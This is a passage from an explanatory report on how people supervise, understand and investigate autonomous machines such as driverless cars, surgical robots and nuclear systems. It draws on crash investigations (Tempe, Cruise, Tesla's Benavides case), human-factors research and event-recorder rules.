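They advise designers to ask the people concerned, before building anything, what they need to know. *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (Taylor, Jay and colleagues, 2022) used interviews to do this. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, 16 people with a stake in nuclear safety said what information they would want in various scenarios, and the researchers compared the answers with how people explain their own behaviour. Such interviews can identify missing information, but people may ask for details that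 would distract them in practice, as the visible formula distracted the participants in the apartment experiments.

### Different explanations for different people

IEEE 7001-2021, which began as project P7001, is a transparency standard from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. It covers five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A system has a separate transparency level for each audience, from 0 (none) to 5.

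The levels for users are as follows:

1. The user has a manual with general principles and examples of expected behaviour.
2. The user can also practise in simulated situations.
3. The user can ask why the system has just done something.
4. The user can ask what it would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs.

For the public, the levels cover things like whether people can tell that a machine is autonomous and what data it collects about them. Certifiers need evidence of how developers designed and checked the system, while investigators and lawyers depend mostly on records. The same machine can therefore score well for one group and badly for another. The waste-store rover would come close to level 4 for its operator, but a certifier could not learn from that how often its vision system fails.

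Zerilli and colleagues thought it excessive to demand that a machine's internal processes be traceable, and cited the P7001 project as an example of that demand. Their objection is reasonable for most users but not for certifiers or engineers. The P7001 standard also grades what information people can get, but the experiments on clinicians show that people may have the right information and still make the wrong decision.

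Engineers can gain the most from explanations because they have time to test them. The heatmaps that failed to protect clinicians from the biased model would probably have been enough for its developers to find the bias. A developer who looked through a few hundred X-rays and saw the heatmaps highlighting bones when the model diagnosed pneumonia would know something was wrong, and could retrain the model and check again. Even a partly wrong explanation can help engineers if it suggests an experiment.

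An operator has to decide quickly whether to let the machine continue, so knowing what it is about to do usually matters more than knowing why. A label on the cystic duct before the cut is more useful than a written explanation afterwards. The apartment experiments also support asking surgeons to identify the duct themselves before they see the robot's label, at least when the operation allows a pause. Both measures work only if the surgeon is still paying attention.

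Explanations of individual past decisions are of limited use to regulators, who need to know about decisions the machine has not made yet. American rules for safety-related nuclear software are an extreme case. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025), they require a documented design basis, comprehensive testing and full traceability of a system's logic and behaviour. The paper says that AI's conflict with these requirements has largely confined it to jobs in nuclear plants that do not affect safety. A written rationale like AutoVLA's would not resolve the conflict, because the regulator would have no assurance that the system actually used the stated logic.

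People injured by a machine want to know what happened and whether anyone could have prevented it. For them, a fluent but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none. If a car's explanation cites a cyclist's sudden swerve as the reason for a manoeuvre the network would have made anyway, the explanation could shift blame on to the cyclist. A court could test the claim by erasing the cyclist from the recording and rerunning the same version of the network, but only if someone had kept both. *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence* (O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues, 2019) similarly calls for a complete record of a surgical robot's actions that a qualified surgeon can review when something goes wrong.

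## Human supervisors and how much they can catch

To stop a mistake from causing harm, a person supervising an opaque machine has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the machine is doing, decide how to respond, and act. Each step takes time, and the machine keeps moving in the meantime.

In this example, a car is driving itself at 60 km/h, or about 16.7 metres a second, and a surgical instrument is moving towards an artery at 10 millimetres a second. The individual times below are invented, but the driver's total is close to the average in published experiments.

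| Step | Driver | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1.0 s, 16.7 m | 0.4 s, 4 mm |
| Understand | 0.8 s, 13.3 m | 0.3 s, 3 mm |
| Decide | 0.5 s, 8.3 m | 0.1 s, 1 mm |
| Act | 0.4 s, 6.7 m | 0.2 s, 2 mm |
| Total | 2.7 s, 45 m | 1.0 s, 10 mm |

If a pedestrian steps out 50 metres ahead, the car covers 45 metres before the driver brakes. It then needs another 20 metres to stop, braking at 7 metres per second squared, so it hits the pedestrian at about 52 km/h. A driver who was already watching the road and reacted in one second would stop 13 metres short of the pedestrian.

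An instrument moving at 10 millimetres a second reaches an artery 5 millimetres away in half a second, while the surgeon is still working out what is happening. *ARTS* (2026), which describes a three-armed research robot for keyhole surgery, reports that the arm travels a further 0.72 millimetres before stopping from that speed, and 7.76 millimetres from 100 millimetres a second. A surgeon who took one second to respond could stop this robot in time only if the instrument was moving at less than about 4.7 millimetres a second. An automatic safeguard could stop it in time at 10 millimetres a second, but not at 100.

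Opacity mainly lengthens the second step. Until the car slows down, a driver who sees a pedestrian ahead cannot tell whether the car has missed them or has detected them and will brake a little later than the driver would. If the driver waits a second to find out, the car travels another 17 metres, but a driver who never waits will keep overriding a car that was about to brake anyway.

### The Tempe crash

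On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with one operator in the driver's seat. Shortly before 10 p.m., the pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across a lit street where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres a second.

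Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, about 350 feet away, and tracked her from then on. But the software's label for her kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
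| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go partly from where it had been. Each time an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. When a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as traffic does. It did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to look out for them and the operators met them routinely.

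Another design decision then delayed the braking. If avoiding a collision required very hard or very sudden braking, the system did nothing for one second, a delay that Uber called action suppression. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision completely. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

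The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact, looked up with about a second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

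The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber's group had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash. In less than a year, the company had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules.

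Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber had a technical or business reason for each of these decisions, but together they left one person, doing a monotonous job, as the only effective protection.

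When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. It removed action suppression and added a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the operator at Tempe, who failed to notice the danger, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners noticed at once that something was wrong, but they could not understand it or correct it in time. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that Boeing had assumed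 pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Airlines knew about MCAS by the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. That crew cut the power to the motor MCAS was using, as Boeing had advised, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail controls by hand.

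### Why watching a reliable machine is difficult

Psychologists had warned about these problems decades earlier. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered people who supervised automated industrial plants and aircraft, and argued that designers who automate a job because they think people are unreliable still leave people the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate.

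One of these tasks is watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites experiments from the 1940s and 1950s as showing that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. *Underload on the Road* reports that performance declines mostly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, dull tasks and rare critical events contribute to the decline, and drivers affected by it are likely to turn to something else. A more reliable machine makes the problem worse because it gives the supervisor less to do.

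The Tempe crash fits this pattern. The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that rarely fails. It concluded that "humans are very poor at" monitoring automation for failures. But loss of vigilance does not explain everything, because the operator had put her phone in the console before she set off.

Supervisors also lose the skills they need to take over. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, and that operators usually have to take over when the process is behaving strangely and requires more skill than normal. Their knowledge of the current situation fades too. In plants under manual control, operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a driver taking over from an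 automated car gets a few seconds.

Bainbridge argued that if a computer has a job because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which she called "an impossible task". If people must monitor the details, she argued, the computer has to use methods they can follow and work at a speed they can keep up with, even when another method would be more efficient. She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to recover.

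Some specialists think that this view of people is too negative. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in human performance is an indispensable asset, though the field tends to treat it as a liability. For example, the day before the Lion Air 737 MAX crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew, and another pilot who happened to be in the cockpit reportedly helped them deal with it. The designers had not planned for a third pilot, and a safety case cannot depend on this kind of unforeseen help.

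### How long it takes to take over

Some cars let the driver do other things but can request help at short notice. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on how long drivers take to respond. In one set of 520 cases it cites, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after the request to make their first deliberate use of the brakes or steering. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

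Some drivers need far longer than average to take over, so a car designed around the average would leave them too little time. Drivers also take longer in heavy traffic. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic and 2.58 in light traffic. Researchers often allow distracted drivers 7 seconds, but some have found this too short, and recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate that the recommended time exceeds the takeover time by an average of 6 seconds, which the driver can use to assess the scene and carry out a manoeuvre. However, drivers may mistake very long warnings for false alarms.

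A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 117 metres in 7 seconds, so it must detect at that distance that it will need help. A learned component that assigns high confidence to a wrong output will not trigger a request for help, and most of these experiments start timing only when the car makes that request. At Tempe the first alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, so the operator would have had to notice the danger herself.

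How quickly people respond also depends on what they already know about the scene. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of their situation looked at the road and switched modes sooner. Awareness was a weaker predictor of how soon they took deliberate control.

Drivers who are supposed to watch the road all the time often take over without being asked. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partially automated cars and examined 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of takeovers by braking or steering, the driver had begun to brake or steer before the automation switched off.

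In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. For these cases, Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch. This does not show that taking over made the situation worse, since the gap was already shrinking and brakes take time to reverse that. But a supervisor who takes over shortly before a predicted collision may still be too late to prevent it.

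Displays that show what a machine is about to do should speed up the second step, understanding. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed experiments on this idea in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* and found that showing people what an automated system was doing and why tended to improve their awareness and performance without adding to workload. The benefit probably depends on what the display shows, since in the apartment-price experiments extra detail made people worse at spotting errors.

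### Surgeons as supervisors

Agler's FDA presentation of August 2026 lists risks that autonomy can add to a medical device:

- The machine may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it.
- Clinicians may follow the machine against their own judgement even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias.
- Clinicians who handle the device less may lose awareness of the patient's condition or of what the device is doing.
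- The machine may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or a sudden change.
- Clinicians may distrust the machine and reject good advice.

The list does not estimate how common these problems are, but it shows that supervision can fail when a surgeon trusts the robot too much and misses its errors, or trusts it too little and interrupts sound movements, perhaps when stopping is dangerous. The risks can also combine. A surgeon who has lost track of the anatomy needs longer to recognise a wrong cut, and may be too late to stop scissors that close in a fraction of a second. Agler suggests human factors testing, in which developers observe how people use a device, as one way to reduce the risks.

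Studies of surgeons working with autonomous assistants have mostly measured things other than how well surgeons catch the robot's errors. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of such assistants, lists results such as shorter operations, lower workload and greater confidence among users. One system that moved the camera by itself cut the time for a task by almost 25%. These are benefits, but researchers would also find lower workload and greater confidence if surgeons had stopped checking the robot. To measure supervision, they would have to make the robot err and count how often the surgeon stopped it.

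*Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* argues that clinicians who supervise such systems must know how the systems fail and stay skilled enough to take over. Automation can make those skills harder to learn and keep. Suppose a surgeon removes 100 gallbladders a year and a robot takes over the 90 easiest. The surgeon then does only the 10 hardest, and trainees have no easy cases to learn on.

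In interviews for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot performed the surgery. They also worried that surgeons would rely on the robot too much. Being present makes it possible to intervene but doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will prevent harm, as the operator at Tempe was present and did not prevent the crash.

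### Remote staff and robotaxi fleets

Robotaxi companies have moved the supervisor out of the car. Their remote staff usually give the car guidance, such as whether it may drive around an obstruction, and leave the steering to the car. They cannot prevent a collision two seconds away, so the car must handle emergencies alone.

In November 2023 Cruise said that its cars were receiving remote help 2% to 4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If one person looks after 20 cars and each needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need help at once about 12% of the time. If ten people shared the work for 200 cars, requests would outnumber staff only about 4% of the time.

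This calculation fails when many cars have the same problem at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered many dark traffic lights. Waymo said its cars could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes asked staff for confirmation, and that the surge of requests caused delays that added to congestion. A stopped robotaxi is usually safe for its passengers, but it may block an ambulance.

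Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, propose a similar arrangement for rescue drones. When a drone has low confidence in whether it has found a victim, it sends the video to a person to check before it acts. If several drones send requests at once, the system ranks the requests by priority, and the drones still waiting decide for themselves. The authors limit the idea to tasks in which people have time to respond. They also note that a vision system can have high confidence in a wrong answer when conditions differ from its training data, so they compare the current scene with that data as well as measuring confidence.

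Remote supervisors also differ in when they step in. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched mobile robots that were going to fail. Novices intervened at significantly different times from intermediate and experienced users. They relied on obvious signs, such as a robot that had stalled or was close to an obstacle, while people who knew how the robot usually behaved could give it more time to recover. Waiting reduces unnecessary interventions when the robot can solve the problem itself, but a supervisor who waits too long when a car is about to hit someone cannot correct the mistake.

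### When supervision works and when it is nominal

People supervise slow processes well. After the bridge accident at Bruce A, the operators had hours to shut the reactor down and reduce the leak, and their normal procedures were enough. Safe stopping points can give supervisors time in a faster process. If a gallbladder robot shows the surgeon which tube it will cut and waits for approval, the surgeon can check the choice without a time limit.

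The surgeon still has to check the tube. If the robot picks the wrong tube in one of every 1,000 operations, a surgeon who performs 200 operations a year will see this about once every five years. By then, approving the cut may have become as automatic as pressing "proceed" was for the Therac-25 operators. Developers can test how many errors surgeons catch by showing them wrong labels in a simulator. If surgeons caught 90% of them, the rate of wrong cuts would fall from one in 1,000 operations to one in 10,000, but if they caught half, it would fall only to one in 2,000. The test would probably overstate how many errors surgeons catch in practice, because people who know they are being tested expect errors. Planting errors in real operations would be dangerous, and Bainbridge warns that operators who meet artificial failures stop trusting the system.

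The supervisor also needs to have only one job. In Yee and colleagues' rabbit experiment, an expert surgeon watched one robot for less than a minute at a time and finished the operation by hand when the robot stopped. The Tempe operator had to watch the road and record events for an entire shift. Operators also need regular practice, so Bainbridge suggests that they either control the process by hand for part of each shift or train on a simulator. Operators can rehearse only known faults on a simulator, so she recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. She also says that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

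A human supervisor cannot prevent harm that comes faster than a person can respond, however well the company chooses and trains its staff. A surgeon cannot stop scissors that are already closing, and remote staff cannot brake in time for a child who runs into the road. Bainbridge held that if a failure develops within a few seconds, the system must respond automatically and reliably, whatever that costs. She concluded that engineers should not build the system if they cannot achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

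## Finding out what happened after an accident

When a machine hurts someone despite its tests, monitors and supervisors, an investigator has to work out what it did. At Tyler, the hospital's physicist did this by reproducing the fault on the Therac-25. That seldom works for a driverless car, because nobody can recreate the same combination of pedestrian, light and traffic. The investigator depends on what the car recorded and on whether its maker hands the recording over.

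### What an investigator needs

| Record | What it helps to establish | What a learned system can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | What the machine could have detected | Camera, radar or endoscope data, if someone saved them |
| Software version | Which program and which weights were running | An exact copy, if the maker keeps every release |
| Internal states | What the machine had worked out before it acted | Object lists or instructions if it works in stages, otherwise millions of unlabelled numbers |
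| Commands | Which signals went to the brakes, motors or instruments | A complete log |
| Human actions | Who was in control and what they did | Pedal, steering or console inputs |

The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's software kept a readable record of how it labelled objects and predicted their paths. If a single end-to-end network had driven the car, investigators would have had the sensor data and the late braking, but no readable record of the steps in between.

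A trained network is a fixed calculation, so running the same weights on exactly the same input produces the same internal states. In principle, an investigator who has both the weights and the input can recalculate every step after an accident, even if nobody recorded those states.

In practice, an exact replay is hard to achieve. A car may compress its video to save space, and the network may give a different answer on the compressed copy. If a hot processor was running late during the accident, a replay on a cool office computer will not reproduce the delay. The recording is also valid only for what the car actually did. If an investigator wants to know whether a newer version would have avoided the crash, the recorded images stop being usable as soon as that version brakes or steers differently, and the investigator needs a simulator from then on.

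Even a perfect replay mainly shows what the machine did. For a learned component, it can identify some conditions of a failure, but it seldom shows which other conditions would cause the same failure. Suppose a replay confirms that a network missed a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. If the investigator lightens the coat in the recording and the network then detects the pedestrian, the dark coat contributed to the failure in that frame. The investigator still does not know why training left the network with this weakness, or which other coats, streets and evenings would produce the same error. With the Therac-25 counter, anyone who read the code could see exactly when the software would skip its check.

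### The TruDi navigation system

Investigators of surgical accidents often have much less evidence. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations but does not move the instruments. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system.

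TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

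Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, denies that TruDi or its AI caused any of the injuries. It told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during the operations.

The increase in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence about the cause. Nobody has confirmed the reports. Many FDA reports lack detail or have passages redacted to protect trade secrets, and the agency sometimes receives several about one event. The reports also do not include the number of operations. Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, roughly a ninefold increase in the annual rate. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation did not change. Publicity may also have encouraged more reports.

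It is also hard to tell whether the learned part of TruDi contributed to the injuries. As Acclarent described it, that part identifies the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses, but most of the injury reports concern the position of the instrument. An error in position could come from the tracking, a poor match between the scan and the patient's head, the display, or perhaps the new software.

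Engineers did trace one such fault. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) states that when surgeons used certain curettes (scraping instruments) with version 2.3.1 of the software, the screen showed the tip in the wrong place. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change" and did not mention AI. Acclarent asked hospitals to stop using the curettes with the system until they installed version 2.3.2. Someone can find a fault like this without understanding how the software works, by holding the tip at a known point and checking where the screen shows it. The recall notice does not connect the fault to either of the patients who had strokes.

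Both of those patients are suing in Texas, and both suits were still in progress in February 2026. The same surgeon operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Fernihough alleges in her suit that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it.

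Much of the evidence is not public. Judges had placed the surgeon's records in Ralph's case and the material supporting Fernihough's claims under protective orders, so Reuters could not see either. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) cites a January 2025 motion in which Ralph asked the court to make the surgeon, who is not a party to the suit, provide evidence. Acclarent had paid the surgeon more than $550,000 in consulting fees, which is a reason to want a recording as well as his account.

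A useful recording would contain the instrument's tracked position, the alignment of the scan with the patient's head, the software's anatomical labels, and what was on the screen. An investigator could then run the software from before 2021 on the same signals. If it showed the instrument in the same wrong place, machine learning could not have caused that error.

Usually only the maker can do this kind of work. Reuters also found 16 reports alleging that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with data display and declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each. Medtronic's conclusions may well be right, but nobody outside the company can check them.

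In 2016 Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues, including Nancy Leveson, published an analysis of 10,624 FDA reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013. The reports covered 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in 14.7% of the reports, electricity arced from instruments in 10.5%, and instruments operated in unintended ways in 8.6%.

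Alemzadeh and colleagues also estimated the number of robotic operations; nobody has published a similar estimate for TruDi. They found about 83 reports of injury or death per 100,000 procedures, a rate that stayed fairly steady over the years even as the number of reports grew. Without that estimate, the growth in reports could have looked like evidence that the robots were becoming more dangerous.

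Most of these robots were teleoperated, and many of their failures were physical. A nurse can see and report a broken instrument tip, but cannot tell whether the arm, the software or the surgeon's hand caused an unexpected movement. If a learned component mislabels a duct, the people in the room may not notice the error and may report the injury as an ordinary complication. Such reports will therefore probably undercount the failures that are hardest to understand.

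### When the company has the recording

Driverless cars record far more than most surgical devices, but outsiders cannot always see the recordings. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, Cruise had enough data to establish the sequence of events. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, later reported that a camera on the car's left side had shown the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

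Regulators took longer to learn about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, also hired by Cruise, found that before Cruise met officials the day after the accident, more than 100 Cruise employees knew the car had moved after the impact. Cruise intended to play the full video and let the officials draw their own conclusions, but in some meetings a poor internet connection disrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

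Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, a $500,000 fine for submitting a false report. The difficulty of working out why the software failed to track the woman's legs had nothing to do with this delay, since the full video clearly showed the car dragging her.

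In the Benavides case, the people seeking the recording had to wait more than five years. The crash involved Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver's constant attention. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a driver in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 bent down to look for a dropped phone while his Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

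The Washington Post's Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, recount what happened to the evidence:

1. Within moments of the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers, received confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did.
2. About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave him some data and told him that it was corrupted.
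3. For years, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot.
4. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the one that held the data. The plaintiffs' expert warned that this could start automatic processes, including software updates, and put the evidence at risk.
5. That October, a hacker working for the plaintiffs examined a copy of the computer's memory instead. Within minutes he found the data and the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

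Tesla then said in court that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving them.

The hacker turned the data into an annotated video for the jury. In it, the car detects a parked vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, and plans a path through the vehicle. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the vehicle, it would have hit the vehicle at about 15 mph.

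Both sides used the same replay. Tesla argued that it showed the driver would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. Tesla also argued that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that the replay showed the car failing to warn him that the road was ending. The replay showed what the car had detected and when, but not why it planned a path through an obstacle it had already detected.

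In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the award at $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending on its page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

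Since the verdict, Tesla has settled several similar cases. In one, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire engine in California in 2023 at about 70 mph, killing the driver. The terms are confidential, and because there was no trial, nobody presented the car's data in open court. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has also tightened access to its crash data, and he could not extract the same data from a car that crashed today.

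### Event recorders

One remedy is to require every automated vehicle to save certain data. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless cars (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation requires a data storage system that, according to UN News (2026), keeps safety-relevant data available for oversight.

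According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, such a system makes a time-stamped entry whenever the automated driving turns on or off, the car leaves its operating domain, or a fallback begins. When a collision or similar event triggers it, the system also saves the car's movements and sensor information. In March 2026 the group drafting the rules agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

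A fourteen-second recording is long enough to investigate many crashes. At Tempe, it would have covered the whole period from the first detection of the pedestrian to the impact, but it would not have shown how often the operator had looked away earlier in the journey.

A recorder triggered only by a collision also misses failures that don't cause one. Waymo's cars, for example, illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, which they could do without hitting anything. If a network overlooked pedestrians 100 times and the car hit someone only once, the recorder would save one example of the problem and miss the other 99. In March 2026, the drafting group was still discussing how to define a near miss and whether recording near misses would improve safety.

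Parts suppliers want less recording. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from their European trade association, CLEPA, warns that excessive data requirements would needlessly increase cloud storage costs. That is a reasonable objection to saving every camera image from every journey, but a weak one to saving 14 seconds after a crash.

The listed data do not include the network's internal calculations, so investigators would still need the exact weights to attempt a full replay.

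Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a professor at Oxford, argued in 2017 that every robot should have an "ethical black box", the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously save sensor data and relevant internal states. In Capgemini's *The need for responsible autonomous systems*, Jirotka says that accident investigators could then examine the robot's record and compare it with other evidence, such as bystanders' videos. She also wants companies to share what they learn. If a car missed a stop sign because of a sticker, for example, its maker could warn other developers without revealing confidential research.

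How much this recorder could explain depends on the robot. On the nuclear waste rover that Luckcuck and colleagues propose, it would save the reason for each decision. On SRT-H, it could show whether the robot received the wrong instruction or carried out the right one badly, but not why a movement went wrong.

Neither kind of recorder guarantees access to its data. The Tesla in Key Largo recorded the crash and sent the data to its maker within moments, but the police and the victims' families went without the data for years. A recorder is much more useful if the law also specifies who must preserve the data, who may copy it and how soon.

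### Crash-reporting orders

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. The latest version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028, three years after it was issued. It applies if the system was on at any time during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

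| Crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Lesser property damage | Monthly report, usually if above $1,000 | No report |

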